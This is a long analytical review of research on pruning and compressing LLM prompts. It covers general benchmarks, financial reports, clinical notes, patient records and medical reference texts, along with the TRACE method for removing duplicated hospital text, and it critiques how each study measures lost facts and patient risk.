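Subject to those limits, there is decent evidence that people can prune many ordinary prompts with little loss in performance. Zhang and colleagues tested six compressors with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku on 13 datasets, covering news, maths problems, long documents and questions about pictures. They set the adjustable compressors to delete half the text. On short prompts, scores fell steadily as the compressors deleted more. On long documents, scores rose at first and fell only after severe cuts.

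Some of the gains were large. For questions about a single long document, the average score (an F1 based on words shared with the correct answer) rose from 0.15 with the full text to 0.22 with LLMLingua-2 and 0.30 with the query-aware LongLLMLingua. For questions that drew on several documents, it rose from 0.10 to 0.31 and 0.33, respectively. This fits the argument that irrelevant text distracts a model.

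I would not read too much into the size of these gains, though.

Randomly deleting half the words left both scores about the same (0.15 and 0.11), which suggests that the models were already making poor use of the full documents. Newer models probably start from a higher baseline and have less to gain.

*FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) tested lighter cuts. Its method uses a small model to estimate how much each token contributes to a task, and keeps the highest-scoring share. The paper tested two estimation methods, GlobEnc and DecompX, on five models, including Llama 3 and OpenAI's o3-mini. With GlobEnc and a 20% cut, the models lost at most 0.7 points when judging whether film reviews were positive, and between 0.1 and 2.6 points on commonsense questions about short stories.

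The controls run by Raiyan and colleagues show that o3-mini could judge most film reviews correctly with much of the text missing. Deleting a random 20% of the tokens lowered its accuracy by about a point or less. At a 50% cut, it judged 89% of the reviews correctly from a random half, 70% from the half that DecompX rated least important, and only 64% from the half that DecompX rated most important. A method for selecting important words can evidently do worse than random selection.

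Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen these benchmarks in training. Another possible explanation is that a film review repeats its verdict many times, so almost any half of the review is enough to identify it. A patient's record may mention an allergy only once, so pruning could remove the only mention.

Chokshi tested word lists on 1,242 English prompts of at most 2,000 characters, drawn from six sources. Chokshi ran each prompt through 15 configurations of the pipeline and compared GPT-4o-mini's answer to the original with its answer to each shortened version, which made 18,630 pairs of answers.

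| Configuration | Fewer tokens | BERTScore of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Control, almost unchanged | 0.9% | 0.978 |
| Stopwords removed | 29.6% | 0.913 |
| "Caveman" mode | 35.2% | 0.910 |
| All techniques together | 40.3% | 0.876 |
| Shorter synonyms only | 0.2% | 0.909 |

In the control, the model's answers varied slightly even though the prompt hardly changed, so 0.978 is the realistic ceiling. Chokshi regards 0.90 as the floor for near-equivalent answers, and removing stopwords keeps the score above it. The synonym row shows that the number of deleted tokens is a poor guide to the damage. Swapping in shorter synonyms saved almost no tokens but changed the answers about as much as removing three tokens in ten.

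### Where it fails

Pruning fails most clearly on school maths problems. When Raiyan and colleagues cut 20% of tokens, every model lost at least ten points, even with DecompX, the better method for this task. The maths results contradict their statement that a 20% cut "preserves performance for most models" across their four tasks. With DecompX, o3-mini's score fell from 96% to 85% after a 20% cut and to 53% after a 50% cut. DecompX still selected useful tokens, since a random 20% cut left o3-mini with only 38%.

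Chokshi is more optimistic about maths. Answers to maths prompts had a BERTScore of 0.915 after a 30% cut, and Chokshi concludes that the model reached the same answer in the large majority of cases. This may be true, because the word lists leave numbers in place, but the study reports no accuracy for its maths problems or multiple-choice questions, even though all have known answers. A worked solution that ends in the wrong number can share nearly all its words with the right one. Creative writing scored lower than maths, at 0.904, although changing a story is usually less harmful than changing the answer to a sum.

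Chokshi's test had its worst result, 0.880, on commonsense questions, where the model had to choose the most likely continuation of a short scene. Chokshi attributes this to the loss of small words that specify the exact situation.

Tasks that combine facts from several documents also suffer. In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) tested LLMLingua with a budget of 350 tokens and had Mistral-7B, a small model, answer the questions. They also asked the questions without any document, which shows how much the model can do from memory. The last column of the table shows how much of the document's contribution survived pruning.

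| Test and measure | No document | Pruned | Full | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several documents), exact match | 0.276 | 0.306 | 0.664 | 8% |
| TriviaQA (one document), exact match | 0.590 | 0.727 | 0.773 | 75% |
| QuAC (conversation about an article), BERTScore | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.869 | 34% |

On HotpotQA, the model did barely better with the pruned documents than with no documents. On QuAC, pruning removed about two thirds of the benefit of seeing the article, although Łajewska and colleagues report a drop of only 3%. The reported drop is small because the model scored 0.834 without the article, and the full article added only 0.035.

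When they gave the model only the relevant HotpotQA paragraphs, the pruned score rose to 0.696, still 0.076 below the unpruned score of 0.772. They conclude that the compressor works poorly on long, noisy text. But LLMLingua shortened these prompts only from 341 words to 312 on average, so the milder pruning may explain most of the improvement.

Łajewska and colleagues also measured grounding, or how well the source text supports an answer. A second model, Claude 3 Haiku, split each answer into claims and scored each one against the original document. For summaries of scientific papers, grounding fell from 0.97 to 0.62 when LLMLingua pruned the paper to about a twentieth of its length. BERTScore on the same task fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, so the summaries still sounded right even though the papers supported much less of their content.

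Zhang and colleagues looked for the same problem by hand. They checked 120 answers for each kind of task and marked the hallucinations, meaning statements that the model had made up. They conclude that every compressor increased hallucination, mainly because models filled the gaps left by missing information. The evidence for this is mixed:

- In summaries, 10% of answers contained a hallucination with the full text and 13% with LLMLingua-2. With 120 answers, that is a difference of about four.
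- On short questions the share rose from 18% to between 20% and 28%, depending on the compressor.
- On long documents it fell from 33% to 24% with LongLLMLingua, although the average share of made-up statements within an answer rose from 8% to 12%.

One published example shows how two models responded to gaps left by compression. Claire tells her brother Daniel not to log on to her computer, because it will crash if both of them are logged on. The compressor cuts this to "Claire has told don't log on we are the same time, it will crash". Claude 3 Haiku's answer began with a remark that the text seemed incomplete. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer had no such remark and advised the children to follow their mother's instructions, although their mother had given none.

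Zhang and colleagues also deleted common words one at a time to see which ones were needed. Removing every "the" made almost no difference, but removing "a" lowered scores, and the same deletion did more harm in long prompts than in short ones. They speculate that models use some uninformative tokens to store intermediate results. Because the analysis covers the words that compressors delete most often, it provides little evidence about rare words on which a decision might depend.

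### A test on financial documents

Choi and colleagues, most of whom work at the bank BNY, appear to have run the best controlled test on financial documents. Their tool combines pruning by predictability with abbreviations for repeated phrases, and it can also round the numbers in tables. They tested it on two sets of questions about financial reports, and it removed 58% of the tokens on TAT-QA and 53% on FinQA. They conclude that accuracy holds up and that banks can use the tool with confidence, but their figures don't consistently support this. The text says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained up to six points on TAT-QA, but a table in the appendix shows it falling from 40% to 38%, and from 46% to 27% when the prompt included three representative examples. On FinQA it rose from 66% to 76%, while GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 had what the paper calls "notable drops". The test may also have been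 small. Every score in one table of FinQA results is an even percentage, as 50 questions would produce. If there were 50, a ten-point change would be a difference of five questions.

In Choi and colleagues' demonstration, the tool shortens a request for "total revenue and net income" to "total revenue income", dropping the qualifier "net". Net income is what remains after costs and tax, so a model could reasonably return a different figure. Choi and colleagues do not count such losses, but they warn that similarity scores alone cannot guarantee that a model will still do its task, and they recommend human review and direct checks of accuracy as well. BNY keeps the tool private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

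*A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) offers indirect support for mild compression of such documents. It replaces the text of tables with images, which use fewer tokens, and deletes no words. Moderate compression left accuracy unchanged on questions about documents with several tables. Stronger compression lowered accuracy and made the models write longer chains of reasoning, which used some of the tokens saved.

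No comparable test on contracts or other legal documents seems to have been published.

### Counting what was lost

Few of these studies count lost facts. Pan and colleagues, Raiyan and colleagues, Chokshi, and Choi and colleagues score only answers or overall similarity. Raiyan and colleagues warn that compression could remove "safety-critical tokens", but they do not measure how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues count made-up statements in answers, a symptom of missing facts.

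Łajewska and colleagues count the named entities that survive, such as people, places and numbers, but only for xRAG, a soft-compression method that turns a whole text into one vector. When a model tried to reconstruct unfamiliar texts from these vectors, it recovered 28% of the entities. Changing the training and using a separate vector for each sentence raised the share to about half. The researchers left LLMLingua out of this count because people can read its output. That also makes its output easier to check than xRAG's, and a count would have been very useful.

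*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It lists every fact needed to answer each of 4,102 questions and checks whether those facts remain after a compressor shortens the source text. A compressor passes a case only if all the facts survive. The sources average 3,100 tokens, short enough for any current model to read in full.

The reason for checking the pruned text directly is that a model can give the right answer from a damaged prompt. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the original prompt says that a motion detector goes off if "at least one person" appears, and the pruned version says "if one person". With each version, GPT-4o-mini answered yes when asked whether a man who had entered the room with a colleague had set it off. A test of accuracy would therefore record no loss, although the rule had changed.

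Man and colleagues built three kinds of test case. In the first, a name in the question could refer to two different people or things, and the compressor had to keep the evidence about both. In the second, one fact held only under a stated condition, and the source said it did not hold otherwise. The third contained several valid findings or rules, some with long supporting passages and others with a single sentence each. The researchers invented the names in the first two kinds so that no model could fill a gap from memory. The last column below covers rules that differ between regions, such as deadlines and requirements, which are about as close to legal text as any of these studies gets.

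| Compressor | Kept the condition | Kept everything, conditional cases | Kept everything, policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIT (selects sentences) | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| BRIEF-Pro (rewrites the text) | 62% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% | 37% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 70% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 71% | 66% |

The four purpose-built compressors, including EXIT and BRIEF-Pro, each kept everything in fewer than 10% of cases overall. The others are general language models instructed to shorten the text. Gemma 4 31B did best overall, keeping everything in 66.8% of cases. The instructions specified what to look out for, including conditions, and gave examples, so a company that simply asks for a shorter version may get worse results.

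These figures apply to pruning in general only with some qualification. Man and colleagues did not test LLMLingua or any other method that deletes single tokens. Their compressors also cut to between 3% and 10% of the original length, much further than most users would. When the length limit went from half the standard setting to double it, the pass rate rose by about 33 points for the strongest models and about four for the weakest.

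GPT-5.2 judged whether each fact had survived, and it agreed with human judges only 93% of the time. If it wrongly marked 7% of surviving facts as lost, a perfect compressor would pass only 75% of the cases with four facts. The true effect is probably smaller, because GPT-5.2 presumably also marked some lost facts as surviving. These errors could account for part of the best models' shortfall, but they could not explain why the purpose-built compressors failed more than nine cases in ten.

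When two pieces of evidence played the same role, the three models in this part of the study usually kept the earlier one more often, by 2.5 to 10.6 points. Corrections that appear later are therefore at greater risk of being removed.

When better models failed, they also tended to lose fewer facts. Man and colleagues looked at 991 cases that all four sizes of Gemma 4 had failed. The smallest model usually lost several facts at once, and it lost only one in 16% of the cases. The largest model lost only one in 61%, and single omissions are harder to notice.

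## Experiments on medical text

Researchers have tested pruning on hospital notes, complete patient records and medical reference texts. Some tests showed clear losses and others showed gains, in large part because they used different measures.

### ConTextual on hospital notes

Piya and Beheshti describe the attention-based filter in their ConTextual system as "removing redundancy while retaining essential information". They tested it on 270,033 hospital notes, averaging 2,267 tokens, each with a summary of the patient's stay, and on 1,473 conversations between patients and doctors, with structured summaries. Llama 3.2 1B both ranked the tokens and wrote the new summaries. It has about a billion parameters, which is very small even for a model of its time, so the results may not carry over to the models that hospitals would use now.

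Piya and Beheshti define a retention ratio but do not state the value they used, so readers can't tell how much of each note the filter removed. Their one worked example goes from 122 words to 63, but it is not a reliable guide. The shortened version contains "Labs" and "UTI", which do not occur in the original note, and a filter that only deletes tokens could not have added them.

The experiment compared summaries written from the full text, from the filtered text, and from the filtered text plus a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts about the patients. Another small model, from Google's Gemma family, compared each summary with the reference summary and gave it three scores from 1 to 5. The table shows two of these scores, along with BERTScore and the time per summary, for which Piya and Beheshti give no unit.

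| Text and measure | Full text | Filter only | Filter and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, main ideas | 4.56 | 3.93 | 4.45 |
| Hospital notes, factuality | 3.89 | 3.77 | 4.55 |
| Hospital notes, BERTScore | 80.77 | 80.97 | 81.48 |
| Hospital notes, time per summary | 3.61 | 12.38 | 14.29 |
| Dialogues, main ideas | 4.39 | 4.70 | 5.00 |
| Dialogues, factuality | 4.06 | 3.84 | 4.67 |
| Dialogues, BERTScore | 82.90 | 82.45 | 83.60 |
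| Dialogues, time per summary | 16.15 | 14.22 | 15.78 |

On hospital notes, filtering alone lowered the main-ideas score by 0.63 and the factuality score by 0.12, but raised BERTScore slightly. On dialogues, it raised the main-ideas score but lowered the factuality score and BERTScore. With the graph added, every quality score exceeded its full-text level except the main-ideas score on hospital notes.

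Piya and Beheshti do not state how many summaries the judge scored, but their figures suggest very few. For the full hospital notes, the main-ideas score has a mean of 4.56 and a standard deviation of 1.33, exactly what eight scores of 5 and one score of 1 would give. The judge's other scores for those notes also fit nine summaries. The scores for filtering alone fit 13 or 14 summaries, and those for the complete system fit 11 hospital notes and six dialogues. If the samples were that small, the fall from 4.56 to 3.93 could easily be due to chance, and the test does not show whether filtering did harm.

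The improvement from the graph does not show that the filter kept the essential information, because the graph may have restored what the filter deleted. A separate program built the graph from the records of 100 patients in the same collection. For each note, the system looks up the patient and adds that patient's problems, tests and treatments to the filtered text. Piya and Beheshti did not test the graph with unfiltered notes, a comparison that would have shown whether the filter contributed anything to the result.

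The graph is also a poor safeguard for allergy information. It can record only that a patient has a problem, underwent a test, or received a treatment. A program that recognises ibuprofen as a drug could therefore record an ibuprofen allergy as treatment with ibuprofen.

The system did not reliably save time either. On hospital notes, the time per summary roughly quadrupled, and the filter accounted for most of the increase. Piya and Beheshti also report almost four times as many summaries per second. Both results can be true only if the system worked on many notes at once.

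The evaluation did not count lost allergies, doses or negations. The judge compared each summary with a reference account of the stay, which may omit an allergy listed at the top of the note. In the worked example, the filter deletes the ibuprofen allergy, and the final summary does not mention it. The summary also adds advice to follow up with neurology, although the original note records only that the neurology team had been consulted. Piya and Beheshti present this example as evidence that the filter keeps clinically relevant information.

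### Discharge notes cut to a fixed budget

Qureshi, Martin and Peng (2026), in *Budget-Aware Routing for Long Clinical Text*, used a stronger model and kept or dropped whole sentences. They took 100 discharge notes from MIMIC, the US hospital database that also supplied ConTextual's notes. A program selected sentences up to a fixed number of tokens, and GPT-4o wrote a summary of the stay from them. The most successful selector, called maximal marginal relevance, chooses sentences one at a time by this score:

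score of sentence i = λ · r_i − (1 − λ) · (similarity of i to the closest sentence already chosen)

Here r_i measures how well the sentence matches the question or the note as a whole, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. An allergy line usually resembles nothing else in the note, which helps it on the second term, which penalizes repetition, but hurts it on the first.

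The median note had 2,175 tokens. Measured against the doctors' own summaries, the model's summaries had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.277 with the full note, 0.277 with 512 tokens, and 0.282 with 1,024 tokens. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that good selection can cut costs without reducing quality, and suggest that removing repeated text helped the model to focus.

When they chose sentences at random as a control, the score was 0.257 with 512 tokens and 0.268 with 1,024. The second figure is only 0.009 below the score for the full note, although about half of a typical note was missing. Because the score barely changes when half the text is removed at random, it will not detect the omission of a single dose.

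Losses were much easier to see when each question had a definite answer. Qureshi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 500 questions about biomedical research, with the source text cut to between 64 and 256 tokens. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which gives each type of answer equal weight. Answers based on the full text scored 0.611.

| Sentences kept | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
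|---|---|---|---|
| First in the text | 0.233 | 0.372 | 0.587 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 0.328 | 0.467 | 0.598 |
| Qureshi and colleagues' own selector | 0.396 | 0.503 | 0.598 |
| Random | 0.412 | 0.514 | 0.587 |

The best selectors lost almost none of the score at 256 tokens, but every method lost about a third or more at 64 tokens. Random selection beat all the designed methods at the two smaller budgets. Keeping the first sentences did worst at those budgets because the key evidence tended to come later, though it had worked reasonably well on discharge notes. A hospital that tunes a selector on one kind of document therefore has little reason to trust it on another.

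Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that neither ROUGE nor BERTScore directly measures clinical safety, and that a correct answer can depend on "a single rare fact". They also warn that a fixed budget may work poorly for long or complex notes. A 512-token budget keeps about half of a 1,000-token note but about a tenth of a 5,000-token note. Patients with many conditions tend to have longer notes, so their notes would lose the largest share.

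### Questions about complete patient records

*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) tested much longer inputs, using MedAlign, a dataset that pairs the records of 275 Stanford patients with questions and instructions written by clinicians. The records average about 78,000 tokens. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered 83 questions about 74 patients, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers against evidence from the record.

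Basu's own method is a small query-aware selector that scores every sentence in the record against the question and keeps the 20 that score highest. Basu trained it on other patients in the same collection, using sentences that shared words with the clinicians' answers. LLMLingua-2, which is query-agnostic, cut each record to about 2,000 words, a few per cent of an average record.

| What the model received | Correct answers | Share of 83 |
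|---|---|---|
| 20 sentences from Basu's selector, plus the five latest events | 21 | 25.3% |
| Combined summaries of successive parts of the record | 12 | 14.5% |
| LLMLingua-2's version of the record | 11 | 13.3% |
| The evidence sentence alone, plus the five latest events | 9 | 10.8% |
| The record cut to 16,384 tokens | 3 | 3.6% |
| 20 sentences from a keyword search, plus the five latest events | 2 | 2.4% |

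Basu calls the 16,384-token version "full context", but it contains only about a fifth of an average record. The cut removes the latest events, which are often the ones a clinician asks about. LLMLingua-2 did better than this truncation, but the study did not compare it with an unpruned record.

The gap between LLMLingua-2 and the selector is ten questions. Basu cautions that differences between individual methods are not statistically significant at this sample size, although 21 correct answers against three is hard to attribute to chance. The ten-question gap also does not isolate the benefit of using the question, because the selector was trained on records from the same hospital, while LLMLingua-2 was trained on council meetings. Keyword search also uses the question, but it did worst of the methods in the table.

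A larger problem is that the model answering the questions was wrong almost nine times in ten, even when Basu gave it little more than the sentence containing the evidence. One sentence was not always enough, because some questions needed several pieces of evidence. But when a model fails this often, its scores show little about whether a compressor kept the evidence. A model twice the size scored 21.7% with the selector, slightly less than the smaller one. Basu checked how often the selector and the search methods kept words from the correct answer, but did not report this check for LLMLingua-2.

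The selector's text contained a word of at least four letters from the reference answer for only 27 of the 79 questions where Basu could apply this check. Unexpectedly, the model did no better on those 27 (22% correct) than on the other 52 (25%), for which the selector had apparently missed the evidence. Basu concludes that text aligned with the question matters more than the evidence sentence itself.

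Another of Basu's checks suggests a less flattering explanation. The judge marked all the answers again without seeing the evidence, this time deciding only whether each one was specific and direct or whether it hedged, refused or missed the question. Of the 83 answers based on the selector's text, 14 passed. The two rounds of marking agreed on 54 of the 83, so only three answers can have passed both. The other 18 of the 21 answers marked as correct in the first round therefore failed the second.

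Basu attributes the disagreement to cautious phrases such as "based on the record". But some of these answers may have been statements that the record contained nothing relevant. If a patient does not take chronic steroids, that would be a correct answer to "Does this patient take chronic steroids?", and the model could produce it without any evidence. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because eight of the 21 correct answers were to requests for summaries or lists.

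If the score even partly reflects a model reporting no allergy whenever its text mentions none, it is misleading about safety. Such a model will be right about most patients but wrong about the ones whose allergy the compressor deleted.

The keyword search failed differently. It usually found sentences that shared words with the correct answer, but the model still got 81 of the 83 questions wrong. Basu classified these errors by hand and found that in 64% of them, the model gave a medically plausible answer based on the wrong item in the record. It refused to answer only once. Cutting the search results from 20 sentences to one raised accuracy from 2.4% to 12.0%, which supports the argument that related but irrelevant text can mislead at least a weak model.

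### Reference passages for medical questions

*K-COMP* (Cho and Lee, 2025) shortens medical reference text rather than patients' records. A compressor with two billion parameters condenses five passages from sources such as research abstracts and textbooks. In one test, this reduced the average input from 978 tokens to 198, a retention ratio of 0.2. The compressor writes a short definition of each medical term in the question before it writes the summary, so its output can contain statements that were not in the passages.

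Cho and Lee tested K-COMP with six reading models and three sets of questions. They used a program called UniEval to rate how factually consistent each answer was with the correct one. The table shows the results for one small reading model and for the strongest of the six.

| Reader and question set | Five full passages | LLMLingua | K-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MedQuAD | 52.45 | 54.65 | 64.05 |
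| GPT-4o, MedQuAD | 64.98 | 55.04 | 63.16 |
| GPT-4o, MASH-QA | 64.81 | 56.73 | 64.06 |
| GPT-4o, BioASQ | 66.15 | 51.11 | 64.38 |

K-COMP greatly helped the small model. GPT-4o, however, did best with the full passages on all three sets, and LLMLingua lowered its score by 8 to 15 points. GPT-4o's answers also rated higher with the full passages under a second method, in which GPT-4 scored them. Today's leading models are stronger, so they may gain even less from having a separate tool shorten the text.

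When LLMLingua compressed the BioASQ passages, the factual consistency of GPT-4o's answers fell by 15 points, but their BERTScore barely changed, from 86.81 with the full passages to 86.85 with the compressed ones.

Cho and Lee print several compressors' outputs for a question that concerns safety directly, "Are there any adults who shouldn't get the meningococcal vaccine?" One of the source passages explains that researchers had not established the safety of one type of the vaccine in people over 55, and recommends another type for them. The compressors handled this in different ways:

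- LLMLingua produced fragments such as "Men ine most or are", from which a reader could not recover the exception.
- K-COMP kept the recommendation but turned a lack of evidence about safety into "safety concerns".
- RECOMP, an earlier method that also writes summaries, listed "those in high-risk groups" among the people who should not have the vaccine. K-COMP's summary of the same passages recommends it for young people in such groups.

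RECOMP's version is the most dangerous because it is fluent and answers the question. This single example does not show how often such errors occur. Cho and Lee compared the summaries by asking GPT-4o to choose the most relevant and informative one, without giving it a correct answer to check against, so their comparison could have missed such errors.

### Cases where deleting text helped

Older evidence suggests that removing medical information can improve a model's decisions. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested models based on Llama 2 on the records of 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal conditions. Removing all normal laboratory results generally improved the diagnoses. The models also tended to do better with one type of examination than with all of them. For example, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy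 on gallbladder inflammation rose by 18.5 points when it was given only the patient's history and radiology reports.

Removing normal results helped the models partly because they were very bad at reading laboratory results. When Hager and colleagues gave them each result with its normal range and asked whether it was low, normal or high, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low results. Current models are much better at such tasks, so removing normal results probably helps them less.

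The rule that Hager and colleagues used deletes results that fall within the laboratory's own reference range, which gives it a medical basis that the predictability scores used by most compressors lack. However, a model cannot distinguish a deleted normal result from a test that nobody performed, and normal results help doctors to rule out diseases. The most useful type of examination also varied with the disease, so a doctor would need to suspect the right diagnosis before knowing what to delete. For pancreatitis, for example, laboratory results alone worked best.

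This is less of a problem when the search has a single known target. Nurses reviewed the charts of 10,066 patients and found 40 cases of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) that had developed as a result of hospital care. *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* (Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small language models could find the same cases in filtered notes.

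One filter kept passages containing terms such as "blood clot" and reduced the median record from 17,189 words to about 6,850. The other kept passages resembling ten example sentences and left only about 217 words, just over 1% of the original. In some conditions the models also received extracts from the discharge summary. Across the filters and models, the systems found 35 to 40 of the 40 cases, which is good for such heavy cuts, but they also produced many false alarms. With the keyword filter, the model with the best overall score found 35 cases, but only about one in six of the patients it flagged had the condition.

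The second filter was designed to discard negations. It was trained to treat a sentence reporting a clot as very different from the same sentence negated, and to keep only the first. This suits a system that flags possible cases for a nurse to confirm. But if an AI assistant for doctors used the same filtered text, it could receive the suspicion of a clot without the scan result that ruled it out. Cheligeer and colleagues found that this filter gave more false alarms than the keyword filter, but did not test whether the missing negations were the reason. They also did not run the models on unfiltered notes, so the results do not show whether the filter or the model caused the missed cases.

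### What models miss without pruning

A fair assessment of pruning has to allow for the facts that models miss even when nothing is pruned. Basu examined this using answers that six models, mostly from 2023, had given to MedAlign questions, and located each correct answer on the patient's timeline. The models were right most often, 59.5% of the time, when the answer lay between 20% and 30% of the way through the timeline. When it lay between 70% and 80%, they were right 37.6% of the time.

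These results are weak evidence for Basu's interpretation that models overlook the middle of a long text. Neither the best nor the worst position was at the centre or the edge, and average accuracy was 43.2% in the middle part of the timeline and 45.2% outside it. Comparing the best and worst of ten positions also exaggerates the effect of position, since some variation would occur by chance.

Strictly speaking, some of these records were pruned, because they were too long for the models to read in full. The average record is more than twice as long as the 32,000 tokens that the study's version of GPT-4 could read at once, and several of the other models had much smaller limits. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because the relevant text never reached the model.

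Omissions also occur in much shorter texts. Piya and Beheshti cite a study in which physicians reviewed GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits and found that 47% left out relevant clinical information and 42% contained invented details. Newer models probably do better, but an omission in a summary of a pruned record is still not by itself evidence against pruning, because the model might have left out the same fact after reading the full record.

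### What these designs can show about patient harm

Comparing average scores can hide harm even when the measure is a good one, because pruning may correct some answers and make others wrong. In an invented example, a model reads the full records of 100 patients, each with one allergy, and reports 60 of the allergies. After pruning, it again reports 60, but these include 15 it had missed before, and it now misses 15 it had reported. The average is unchanged, although 15 patients are at greater risk. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the two answers for each patient. None of the studies above reports how many questions a model answered correctly from the full record and then got wrong after pruning.

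Even a direct count of lost facts would probably overstate the harm to patients, though nobody knows by how much. A deleted allergy harms a patient only if the model would otherwise have used it, the doctor relies on the model's answer, and no pharmacist or electronic warning catches the mistake. These studies did not measure any of those steps. Other checks may catch fewer errors than they seem to, because a doctor who uses a summary to avoid reading a long record is unlikely to check that record for what is missing.

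Small tests can show that a method deletes critical facts, but they cannot show that it does so rarely. Suppose researchers had checked one allergy in each of 83 records, the number of questions in Basu's test, and every allergy had survived. If the chance of losing an allergy is p, the chance of seeing no losses is (1 − p)⁸³. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 3.5%, so a perfect result would still be compatible with losing one allergy in 30. To rule out a loss rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 records, each with a known allergy, and no losses.

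## Removal of copied text from hospital records

Much of a hospital record repeats text from earlier in the record. A program that deletes only the repeats should leave one copy of each fact, and unlike a token filter, it doesn't have to judge which words matter. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (April 2026, revised October 2026), Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues tested this approach on millions of notes with a program called TRACE.

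### Why hospital notes repeat themselves

Record systems in the United States mostly require a separate note for each encounter and each author. To keep a lasting fact such as an old stroke visible, a clinician has to copy it into the newest note. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, call this copying a rational response to software poorly suited to the task.

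Templates add standard text and often laboratory results and vital signs. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) found that unclear billing rules led surgeons at one teaching hospital to write more than they needed to. One surgeon had designed templates to satisfy every rule, including a rule that called for a separate skin examination. *Addressing Note Bloat* (Genes, Sills and colleagues) also lists worries about malpractice claims as a reason for long notes.

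Steinkamp and his co-authors measured duplicate text in 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals wrote between 2015 and 2020. They counted a word as duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already occurred in the same patient's record. By that measure, 50.1% of all the text was duplicate, and 45.9% of the duplicate text came from a different author. The figures vary with the definition used. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 2.3 million inpatient notes in which copied text made up 19% of the content.

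Copied text also goes out of date, so the full record is not a safe baseline here either. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, compared the copied text in 173 intensive-care notes with drug charts, orders and test reports. They found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. In one case, a doctor had copied "No new imaging" from two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans or X-rays in the previous 24 hours.

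### How TRACE works

TRACE has two parts. The first uses data from Epic, a widely used record system, which lists the templates and earlier notes that went into each note but not which passages came from them. TRACE compares the note with each listed source, finds the longest run of characters they share, and repeats the search on the text to either side. It ignores matches of fewer than 50 characters so that short pieces of context stay in place.

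The second part covers notes without such data, including those from other record systems. It splits every note into sentences and paragraphs and counts the ones with at least 50 characters, not counting spaces. TRACE treats a passage as template text if it occurs in the records of more than five patients, and as copied if it occurs more than once in one patient's record.

TRACE keeps the first instance of a copied passage and deletes the later ones, but it deletes every instance of template text. The argument that one copy remains therefore applies only to copied text, which made up about 80% of the characters that TRACE flagged.

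Suppose six patients' notes contain the sentence "Severe penicillin allergy: do not give any beta-lactam antibiotics". The second part of TRACE would classify it as template text and delete it from all six records. A model that also receives the hospital's allergy list would still have this information, but a model given only the notes might not. Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE may remove clinically relevant phrases when their wording hardly varies between patients, and hospitals often standardise the wording of warnings. Among the common types of note, patient instructions and discharge instructions had the most template text, at 62% and 58%, and these contain the warnings about what patients should avoid.

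### How much it removed and what that would save

TRACE removed 47.3% of the text from the complete records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients. The average reduction per patient was lower, at 39%. Cahoon and colleagues used four other groups of patients, with 5.3 million notes in total, to test whether deletion did any harm.

| Group | Size | Text removed | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
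| Liver transplant | 285 patients | 21% | Existing conditions, five-year survival |
| Obstetrics | 42,130 deliveries | 31% | Details of the birth, heavy bleeding afterwards |
| Stanford inpatients | 50,000 admissions | 30% | Readmission within 30 days |
| MIMIC-III, a public database | 45,135 admissions | 12% | Readmission within 30 days |

The study's summary combines two separate results when it states that TRACE removed 47.3% of chart text while preserving performance. The groups in which the researchers measured performance lost only 12% to 31% of their text.

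The first version of the study estimated that Stanford's main health system would save $9.5 million a year. It multiplied 220,167 fewer tokens per patient by about 2.06 million visits a year and GPT-5.2 pro's price of $21 per million tokens, assuming that a model reads the patient's entire history once per visit. At that price, reading an average unpruned record would cost nearly $10, so a hospital might well choose a cheaper model or send only part of the record. With GPT-5 mini, the estimated saving was about $113,000. The October version uses newer models and subtracts the cost of running TRACE. Its estimates range from $325,300 a year with Gemini 3.8 Flash to $4.52 million with GPT-6 Astra.

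### Effects on extraction and prediction

In the extraction test, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted details that clinicians had also extracted by hand from the notes of 277 liver patients and 100 women who had given birth. After TRACE removed text from the notes, the average F1 score rose by 0.4 points for the liver patients and fell by 0.9 points for the women who had given birth. Neither change was statistically significant. Removing the same amount of text at random did more harm, so the test could detect at least some kinds of damage.

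Some individual results were less reassuring than the averages. For the mode of delivery, F1 fell by three points, with a 95% interval from −7 to 0. We would expect this pattern if, among 100 deliveries, three answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way. Three cases could easily be chance, particularly as the researchers tested about 20 details. But a real fall of three points could still pass their exploratory tests, in which they counted TRACE as no worse than the original notes if they could exclude a fall of five points or more.

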